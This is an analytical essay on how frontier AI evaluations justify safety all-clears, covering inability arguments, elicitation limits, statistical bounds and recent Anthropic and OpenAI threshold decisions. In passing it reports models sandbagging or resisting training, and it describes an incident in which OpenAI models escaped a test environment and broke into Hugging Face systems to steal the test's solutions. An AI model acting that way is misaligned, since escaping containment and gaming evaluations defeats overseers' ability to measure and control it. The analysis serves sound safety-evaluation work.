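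An analyst doesn't need to add up the risks of separate routes if every route, listed or not, shares a condition. If that condition has a 2% probability, the total risk is at most 2%. Broadening the condition makes the necessity claim safer, but the condition's absence then becomes less likely and harder to demonstrate. For example, an intruder needs some way into a network, but it doesn't have to be phishing, because an unpatched vulnerability may also provide one. If phishing and exploiting a vulnerability each had an independent 30% chance of working, there would be a 51% chance that at least one did.

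### From test to capability, and from capability to harm

The advantage of necessity is also limited to the inference from capability to harm. In the inference from test result to capability, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with better elicitation.

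Their example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in software. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them given several. Passing a test is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one, although success on a controlled task doesn't guarantee success in a messier setting.

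| | From test to capability | From capability to harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Strong: the model passed, so it can do the task. | Weak: the other conditions for harm may be missing. |
| **All-clear** | Weak: the model failed, but may still have the ability. | Strong: without a necessary ability, the route is closed. |

An alarm and an all-clear therefore each contain one weak step. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models with some ability lead to harm, as do 0.1% of models without it, by other routes. If we knew for certain which models had the ability, the risk would be 50 times higher for those that did. Now suppose that we have only a test for the ability, and that a model has a 99% chance of having the ability if it passes and a 30% chance if it fails. If the result gives no other information about the risk, the probability of harm is about 5% after a pass (0.99 × 5% + 0.01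 × 0.1%) and 1.6% after a failure (0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.1%), so the risk is now about three times higher after a pass, instead of 50.

Harm is still unlikely after the alarm. After the all-clear, the risk is about 16 times what it would be if the model lacked the ability. A better test would make the all-clear much more reliable but would barely improve the alarm, because the doubt after an alarm is about everything outside the model. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) therefore want developers to show a large margin of safety before relying on a model's inability.

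### Human misuse and autonomous AI

Both steps of an all-clear are easier to defend when the danger comes from people misusing a model than when it comes from a model acting on its own. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart say that a model's failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if the model must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. The argument fails if there is another path that evaluators did not anticipate. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the assumption for misuse, provided they understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do.

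This condition is demanding, but it has a clear limit. Human attackers mostly use methods that experts can study. A biologist, for example, can list the stages of building a virus and say which ones beginners fail at. Evaluators also only have to find what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do, and they can gain an advantage by testing versions of the model that attackers cannot obtain. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs this way, but perhaps not states. They add that the advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

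Necessity arguments also need less data than full risk estimates. Anterola and colleagues could not derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons, partly because they lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. To rule out the novice's route, an analyst would need only good evidence that the novice cannot complete one of the stages.

A model acting on its own might not follow any of the listed stages, because it could find a method that no human would use and that doesn't require skill at the proxy tasks. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might identify biological threats that people miss. Evaluators would have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities, even if it were misaligned and sandbagging. In the bound, u is larger for autonomous AI, and there is less basis for estimating it.

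Some necessity claims about autonomous AI are still fairly secure. A model presumably has to learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, because the second skill includes the first. Barnett and Thiergart caution, however, that nobody can yet prove such orderings rigorously. Necessary conditions outside the model may be easier to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Engineers can inspect a system's access and permissions directly, but have to infer its abilities from its behaviour. However, a model that is good at hacking might obtain access that nobody gave it, so these arguments also depend on what the model can do.

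The difference between misuse and autonomy will probably shrink as models get better at planning, because a human attacker could then ask the model for a route that no expert has listed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that AI may help plan an attack, but excludes completely novel threats from its models as "unknown unknowns".

### Does partial coverage still help?

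A defender of evaluations could reply that testing can be worthwhile even if the list of routes is incomplete. If a test shows that a model would help novices, and the developer fixes this before release, fewer people can cause harm. In the example above, reducing the 0.05 term to 0.01 would lower the bound from 0.10 + u to 0.06 + u, whatever u is. Developers already combine imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls defence in depth.

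The reply is correct but limited, and Barnett and Thiergart accept much of it. They think developers should probably run evaluations even when they cannot justify the evaluations' assumptions, but they object to using the results to claim that a system is safe. Closing one route can support the claim that a model is safer than before, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The value of u may change when a listed route closes, because an attacker may look for another route, and some of the risk may move instead of disappearing. This shift is probably small for novices, who needed the model because they had few other options. A state or a well-funded group has many more options, and a capable autonomous system might have some that nobody else has considered.

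## What does the absence of a precursor license?

If a model lacks an ability that some harm requires, its developer can make an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do what the harm requires. The evidence usually comes from rule-out tests, chosen so that failing one suggests the model lacks the ability. At best, the argument rules out the routes to harm that need the ability, but not routes that nobody has listed. It also depends on several claims about the test, the testers and the future, most of which are harder to check than the test score.

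### The inability argument, step by step

*Safety Cases*, from March 2024, gives one of the first full statements of the method. The developer starts by naming an unacceptable outcome, such as terrorists using its model to develop a bioweapon. It then has to defend six claims:

1. A red team has identified the strategies that users, or the model itself, could follow to bring about the outcome if nothing restricted them.
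2. The team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that cannot do them cannot carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, such as demonstrations by people who can do the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers.
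6. The red team is roughly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model are.

The developer observes only that the model failed. They assume that fine-tuning would have revealed a hidden ability, and *Safety Cases* lists several ways this assumption could be wrong. The model might be able to do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't contain. The training might go badly or use too few examples. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training.

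Comparing the red team with the attackers also takes judgment. Red teams will miss some strategies, and they are especially unlikely to find the best scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends that developers test easier versions of the dangerous task as well. If a model fails even these, it has a margin of safety, and an ordinary improvement in scaffolding is unlikely to make it dangerous. GPT-2, an early and very weak OpenAI model, has a large margin.

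An inability argument has to show only that one condition necessary for harm is missing, but it fails if any of its premises is false. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the six claims and doesn't know how they are related, it can count on only 70% confidence that all six are true, or 74% if the claims are independent. If one of the claims is false, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

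The method also stops working as models improve. *Safety Cases* rates it as strong for weak systems but says it scales poorly, because an AI system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. One of its sample proxy tasks is setting up an account on an online marketplace for small jobs, which stands in for surviving and earning money on the internet. A task this easy can help rule out the dangerous ability only while models fail it.

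### The UK's cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a full inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They were from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It lists the assumptions behind each division as side-claims, and the ways the argument could fail as "defeaters".

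The top-level claim is that the whole system poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues put it in words instead of numbers because they thought nobody could yet measure such a risk reliably. The claim branches into types of risk, including cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control. The cyber branch divides into conventional attacks, which experts can list and test for, and novel ones, which they cannot.

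For novel attacks, then, the template drops the argument from inability. The developer should instead monitor how people use the system, revise the safety case if a new kind of attack appears, and have an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The template's defeaters are that harm may spread faster than anyone can respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

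For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the system can't help with these, it probably can't help with anything harder.

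This step is weaker than it looks because a task that is easy for people may not be easy for a model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems may have very different strengths from humans because of how developers train them. A model might fail a task that an apprentice finds simple and still complete one that most experts find hard. The developer therefore needs some evidence that the tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for the model as for people.

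The template next replaces "helps a non-expert attack infrastructure" with a measurable proxy, performance on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the solver has to recover a hidden string of text from a target system, so a computer can score the result. The claim is that the system cannot raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", and the developer sets the pass mark by measuring how non-experts and apprentices score without help. Evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the system does badly on, and adding up separate scores can hide what a combination of skills would achieve.

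The template's bottom level contains the test results and the evidence that the testers tried hard enough. How hard they must try depends on the attacker. To represent sophisticated attackers, they should keep improving prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the system no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. But a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to train on, which would make its version of the model better than the evaluators'. The template allows for this by setting a low maximum score for passing.

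The argument starts from "the system scored below the apprentice level", moves to "it cannot help a non-expert attack infrastructure", and then, together with the other risk models, concludes that "conventional cyber risk is acceptable". Some of the side-claims are assumed without support, including the claim that the template covers every important reason why a test might understate ability. Goemans and colleagues also note that their claims are all either true or false, and suggest that developers assign probabilities to them.

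The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes the template as suitable for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should fall as scores approach the pass mark, because any error in the tasks or the mark then matters more. Beyond that mark, a developer would also need to show that its safeguards work. By 2026 some models had clearly passed it on certain routes. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had completed a full network attack on the cyber range, so it could not be called unable to carry one out.

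### Bottleneck assessments and other revisions

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a similar case built on red lines, meaning abilities that a system must not have, and warned that the sketch might be neither sufficient nor sound. Developers have since made the idea routine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls the procedure a bottleneck assessment in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Experts name an obstacle that has kept people from causing severe harm, and evaluators test whether the model removes it. For example, if the obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, evaluators test whether the model can get novices through laboratory protocols.

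A bottleneck assessment takes more resources than a relative capability assessment and fewer than a threat simulation. In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares a new model's scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a large part of a realistic attack from start to finish, as in the novice trial by Hong and colleagues. The simulation doesn't depend on experts having picked the right obstacle, but it takes too many resources to repeat for every model.

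Developers often decide whether a bottleneck remains by comparing test results with the performance of human experts. If a novice using the model performs well below someone with a doctorate in virology, developers can conclude that the model hasn't overcome the bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. The novice trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because a few novices completed the core workflow with only the internet.

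The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these assessments can fail in several ways. Experts may identify the wrong bottleneck. For instance, a model that cannot devise new biological threats might still help someone produce a known one. A model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released next year. The assessments also leave out obstacles outside the model, such as restricted materials, so a positive result may look worse than it is.

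The most awkward failure occurs when an attacker combines two models, one good at generating ideas but bad at working out the details, and the other the reverse. Each model fails a bottleneck assessment by itself, but together they can get the attacker past the bottleneck. The all-clear for one model therefore depends on which others people can obtain, and a competitor's release could invalidate it even if the developer changes nothing.

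Specialists in safety engineering have objected to the method more broadly. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power and aviation but left out much of what made it work. They fault the cyber template for supporting its claim about novel attacks with evidence but no argument to connect the two. Their larger complaint is that many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, whereas engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, as well as because it didn't crash in tests.

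A developer that has removed dangerous biology from the training data has a reason, apart from the test, to expect the model to lack the ability. If the model then fails the test, the result confirms that expectation, and the developer's inability argument depends less on the testers' skill. Feakins and colleagues mention such changes to training as something a safety case should cover.

Testing can itself be dangerous, which is another reason not to wait until release. CSIS describes the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled testing environment during a cyber evaluation. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the test's solutions. A safety case limited to deployment would not have covered this harm, because it happened before deployment.

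### Do the premises hold?

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that regulators should make developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks are valid, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

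Complete threat modelling is the hardest of these to defend, because no test result can show that a list of routes is complete. Proxy validity is easier to examine. The dangerous task must require the proxy, so in practice the proxy should be part of that task or an easier version of it. A proxy that is too hard gives false reassurance. For example, a model that fails every puzzle only elite hackers can solve may still be able to help an amateur break into a badly maintained server.

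Evaluators often prefer hard tests because easy ones saturate, but failing a hard test helps rule out danger only if the dangerous task is at least as hard as the test. The same applies to tests of component skills. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that narrowly fails at every component might learn what it is missing from material a user gives it in conversation. A narrow failure is therefore much weaker evidence against danger than a complete one.

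GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory errors rose from 5% to 71% after another team gave it better scaffolding. An all-clear based on the poorly elicited 5% score would have been wrong when the developer issued it, and nobody would have known until someone wrote better software.

In a more recent but less clear-cut example, Mythos Preview completed the cyber range twice as often as in an earlier evaluation. Better elicitation could explain the increase, but so could a change in the model or luck, since the earlier 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate as high as 61% at 95% confidence. The earlier result therefore did not provide a firm upper limit on the model's ability.

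Barnett and Thiergart thought later models' abilities might be easier to elicit, because developers would train the models to act on their own and the models would depend less on special scaffolding. They called this prediction very uncertain. Even if it is right, evaluators would still need to know when to stop trying, and they have no principled way to tell whether they have found a model's best performance.

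A model might also underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning helps against this when people can demonstrate the task, because training will keep correcting a model that holds back. It doesn't help with abilities that no human has, since nobody can supply the examples. This is a much bigger problem for autonomous AI than for misuse.

### What zero successes prove

Even with perfect elicitation, a model that fails every run may simply have been unlucky, or its testers lucky. Suppose the model has a probability p of succeeding on each run and the runs are independent. The probability that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which a completely clean record would occur 5% of the time:

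upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the general form of this limit, which dates back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the success rate could still be as high as 26%. After 0 in 100, it could be as high as 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/n once n is fairly large. Doctors use it for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

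Even with a limit of 3%, an attacker could be likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. By the definition of the limit, if the true rate were 3%, an attacker who made as many attempts as the testers did would have a 95% chance of at least one success. So 100 failures in testing do not rule out that an attacker with 100 attempts would very probably succeed, provided that they could recognize a success. An attacker breaking into a server would know at once, but one attempting a step in making a virus might not find out for weeks and would use up materials with each failure.

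Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the question as a formal test. The evaluator chooses a maximum acceptable success rate, runs the model repeatedly, and checks whether the results are good enough evidence that the true rate is lower. They applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited conclusions that a capability was absent rested on too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them.

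Evaluators may need more trials than they expect. If the maximum acceptable rate is 1%, a test that requires 299 runs without a success protects against approving a model at or above that rate. But a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. A test with more runs could allow a few successes and still approve such a model, so requiring zero successes isn't always the best design.

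Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential version, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops as soon as there is enough. If the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. They add corrections for testing many capabilities at once. If 20 dangerous capabilities were all exactly at the maximum rate, and each independent test had a 5% chance of a false all-clear, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false all-clear. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20, which raises the requirement from 299 clean runs per capability to 597.

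Passive testing can be hopeless for very rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a test of 100,000 prompts that produces no harmful output. This result would at least halve the odds that the model has a given rate of harmful output rather than half that rate, but only if the given rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. The paper audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

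A better test can give stronger evidence of safety than a longer one. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is strong evidence of safety from a single campaign. A passive benchmark comparing harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide the same evidence. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the likelihood ratio for a failure is only 0.67. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore isn't enough to make a failure informative. The campaign must also fail much more often against safe models than against dangerous ones.

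More runs cannot correct for bad elicitation. Evaluators could have tested GPT-4 Turbo with the original software thousands of times and measured the 5% very precisely without learning anything about the 71%. The confidence limit applies to the success rate of this model with these tools on tasks like these, and an attacker can change the tools.

### Why an all-clear expires

An all-clear can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. People often publish better prompts and scaffolding soon after a release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers treat results as valid for a limited time. Some systems also keep learning after release. *Safety Cases* describes a hypothetical model that cannot help with biological weapons at release but works out the missing steps after further training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

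Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones. While the model and the available methods stay the same, a red team of 100 full-time contractors could plausibly outperform all the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model. It could not outperform everyone who will work on improving AI methods over the following years. The developer should therefore repeat the tests as methods advance, and withdraw or restrict the model if the results change. Once the weights have been published or stolen, the developer can still repeat the tests but can no longer withdraw the model.

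Concluding that the next model will also lack a dangerous ability takes stronger assumptions. The usual plan is to test for a precursor that should appear before the dangerous ability and to treat its absence as permission to continue. Barnett and Thiergart say this works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability and the gap between the two is large enough. They think developers cannot currently justify either assumption with any rigour. The precursor and the dangerous ability might come from the same underlying improvement and appear together, in which case there would be no warning.

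The gap has to be long enough for someone to find the precursor and do something about it. Let L be the lead time from the precursor to the danger, T the interval between tests, and R the time needed to respond. In the worst case the precursor appears just after a test, so evaluators don't see it until the next one. The response is then ready in time only if

T + R < L

Suppose the precursor is the ability to complete hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and the danger begins at 16 hours, which is three doublings later. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the lead time is 12 months. A developer that tests every six months and needs three months to respond has three months to spare. If the doubling time falls to two and a half months, the lead time is seven and a half months and the response comes too late. At the original pace, one missed detection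 would also make the response too late, because the next test would be another six months away.

These figures are invented, but progress in this field is fast. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months, according to CSIS. Developers can shorten T only so far, because nobody can run evaluations constantly, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes. They could schedule tests by progress instead of by date, for example after every set increase in training compute. But a compute-based schedule would miss gains from better algorithms or scaffolding, which Barnett and Thiergart point out can close the gap with no extra compute.

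*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models what happens when tests catch the danger late. It places danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and assumes that the true level rises by one unit per period. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests detects, so it can be too low but not too high. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit, and the true level has reached y, the probability that they have still not noticed the crossing is

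e^(−k(y − 5))

The model has two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other (rates of 2 and 0.5 fit the published results). If evaluators test equally well across the whole scale, the more sensitive set detects the crossing after half a period on average. The less sensitive set takes about one and a half periods and has a little under a 10% chance of never detecting it.

The difference grows if evaluators have few tests for the highest levels of danger. Suppose the detection rate falls to 0.1 per unit above level 6. The weaker tests then have a 40% chance of missing the crossing, against about 10% for the better ones. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Moving all the tests above level 6 isn't a good solution, since evaluators would then know very little about how close the system was to the threshold before it got there.

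Even a steady testing programme underestimates the danger. Once the true level is well above zero, the estimate falls short by about 1/k on average, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the weaker ones. A developer with only the weaker tests that wants to act when the true level reaches 5 should therefore act when its estimate reaches about 3. This is one way to set a safety margin, but it requires knowing k, which nobody has measured for real evaluations.

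The model puts all dangers on one scale, assumes no false positives, and uses illustrative numbers. Its treatment of delay is still useful because it separates late detection from missed detection. It also allows for a failure that better tests would not fix, in which evaluators notice the crossing quickly but the developer, working to a deadline, dismisses the result as a false positive.

### What a well-formed all-clear says

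A useful all-clear is specific enough for someone else to find it wrong. It names the harm, the attacker and the route, along with the version of the model and the tools that the testers used. It gives the number of runs and the resulting limit, and not just the word "failed". It also explains why the attacker would need the ability, since the test itself cannot show this, and says when the finding lapses. A hypothetical example might read:

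> Version 3 of our model failed all 600 independent runs of our vulnerability-discovery tasks, even with web search, a code interpreter and the best scaffolding we could build by 1 June. At 95% confidence, it succeeds in fewer than 0.5% of such runs. Outside experts agree that a non-expert could not use it to break into a patched industrial control system unless the model could do these tasks. This finding lapses on 1 December, or sooner if we change the model, if better scaffolding appears, or if another available model can do the tasks. It does not cover trained attackers, phishing or stolen copies of the model.

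Such a statement is much narrower than "the model is safe", and a company may be reluctant to publish it. But an outside expert could challenge it by building better scaffolding, describing an attack that doesn't need the tasks, or pointing to another model that can do them. To extend the finding to its next model, the developer has to add an estimate of the lead time, the date of the next test and the time it would need to respond.

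## What follows once a precursor appears?

When a model passes a rule-out test, its developer loses a reason to think the model is safe. The result does not show that the model is dangerous, because other conditions necessary for harm may still be missing.

The appearance of a precursor can change what a developer should do even if the new model is probably harmless. In the earlier worked example, a model that failed the troubleshooting test had a 0.8% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed had a 26% chance. If a developer's last model failed and its new one passes, the risk is about 33 times as high. Safeguards that cost a twentieth as much as the harm they would prevent are worth adding whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, so the new model's 26% chance justifies them.

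Some tests have a separate threshold for each conclusion. In Anthropic's long written tasks on acquiring a virus, a score below 50% rules out the need for a certain level of safeguards, a score above 80% establishes the need, and anything in between calls for more evaluation, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. The higher score establishes that the model needs those safeguards, but not that anyone will use it to make a virus.

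### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding of danger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The policy groups the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2025) for the two models that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but that it could no longer rule this out. It called the stronger safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on virus acquisition tasks and had behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before.

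Although Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4, it could still rule out the need for ASL-4 for that model and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. The new safeguards focused on biology, so they made little difference to Opus 4's overall results. On a large set of plainly harmful requests, the model responded harmlessly 98.4% of the time without the safeguards and 98.8% with them. When Anthropic ran the biology requests again, the safeguards blocked all the harmful responses.

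### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6: the tests run out

By late 2025 the harder question was whether Claude models had reached the next two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treats this ability as a possible early warning of broader autonomy, and worries that automated AI research could outpace its methods for managing risk. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can raise a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one.

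Anthropic built sets of small research tasks to test whether a model had reached its AI R&D-4 threshold. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, explained that a model unable to do most of the tasks in one set could not meet the standard for an entry-level researcher. A low score would therefore be strong evidence that the model had not reached the threshold, while a high score would only call for closer scrutiny.

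| Task | Mark | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of research tasks, weighted score | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Speeding up a kernel (a low-level computing routine), best result | 100× | 252× | 190×, or 427× with experimental scaffolding |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× | 34× |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests passed | 90% | 69% | 66% |

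Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the level beyond which these tests could no longer clearly rule out danger. The compiler task, which Anthropic estimated would take a person 40 hours, was still too hard for it. Most of the tasks were also short and well defined, whereas a researcher has to keep a project going for weeks, work with colleagues and decide what to do next. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 could not do this, so the model had passed tests of some necessary skills but apparently lacked others.

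To support that judgement, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, most of whom were among its heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic would count the survey as an all-clear if fewer than half thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its effect on productivity was below a threefold increase. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement with significant caveats. The median estimate was that it doubled productivity.

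None of the 18 staff believed that the model could do the job, but this is limited evidence that it can't. If they had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 15% of such staff believing it could. They were also judging the same model from similar experience, so their answers are not 18 independent tests of what it can do.

For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether better scaffolding and tools could probably make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, 11 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection,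 and it recorded the final result as 0 of 16.

The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic mentions no similar check on the 11 who had said the model was unlikely to succeed. If any of them had misunderstood the question in the other direction, the survey would not have caught it. Anthropic also had not set a threshold for this survey in advance.

The kernel task gave another reason for doubt. With experimental scaffolding, Opus 4.6 made the routine 427 times faster, more than double its best result with the standard setup. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. The gap between the two setups suggested that the standard tools were limiting the model's performance. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, but called the case for this "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross the threshold in the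 near future.

The biology results were also close to the threshold. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures out of a possible 18. Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic had registered two warning signs: an average below 4.5 failures with the model's help, or a score more than twice that of a group with only the internet. The Opus 4.5 group averaged 5.8 failures and scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but admitted this was less clear than it would like, partly because it had limited information on what state weapons programmes need.

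### Why Anthropic said the tests would stop being "load-bearing"

A test matters when a decision depends on its result. Under Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, a model that reached AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to writing such a case, called a sabotage risk report, for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

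After that commitment, the test result no longer determined whether Anthropic had to write the report. The company said it could comply with its policy without making difficult decisions about models near the threshold. It still planned to improve the tests, which can show how fast models are progressing.

Anthropic honoured the commitment for Opus 4.6. In that model's sabotage risk report, Anthropic argued that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". The report covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions, so it could not replace the evidence on biological misuse.

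The commitment also covered only the AI R&D-4 safeguards, so it would still matter whether a model had reached the next threshold, AI R&D-5. That threshold is the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically, and Anthropic had not yet worked out detailed safeguards for it.

### From pass marks to overall risk

Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted the third version of its RSP. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new policy puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on its overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models and must explain how any significantly more capable model affects the previous report.

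Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy. It had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. This conclusion depended on judgement because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests.

For some later models, Anthropic relied on comparison with other models instead. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, made a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very little risk from misalignment.

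Such a comparison is only as reassuring as the case for the older model. If the older model is acceptable because of its safeguards, the new one needs safeguards at least as good. Small gains that the tests miss could also add up over several releases. Anthropic warned of a similar problem with one of its biology tests, where gradual changes could hide the crossing of an important threshold. For that reason, it declined to treat the test as a strong all-clear.

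By September 2026 Anthropic was releasing the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, had additional safeguards against certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A test of the underlying model's abilities would give the same result for both, so any difference in safety has to come from the safeguards and from who gets access.

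Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, has been fairly positive about the newer approach. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down". After reading the company's August 2026 risk report, he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first, because they contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming.

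### OpenAI: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had also been adding safeguards before it was sure a model needed them. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. In July, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, as High in biology. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

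The decision about GPT-6 Astra concerned the higher Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

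On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI based this on expert assessments and preliminary results from the previous few days, but published no scores. It nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

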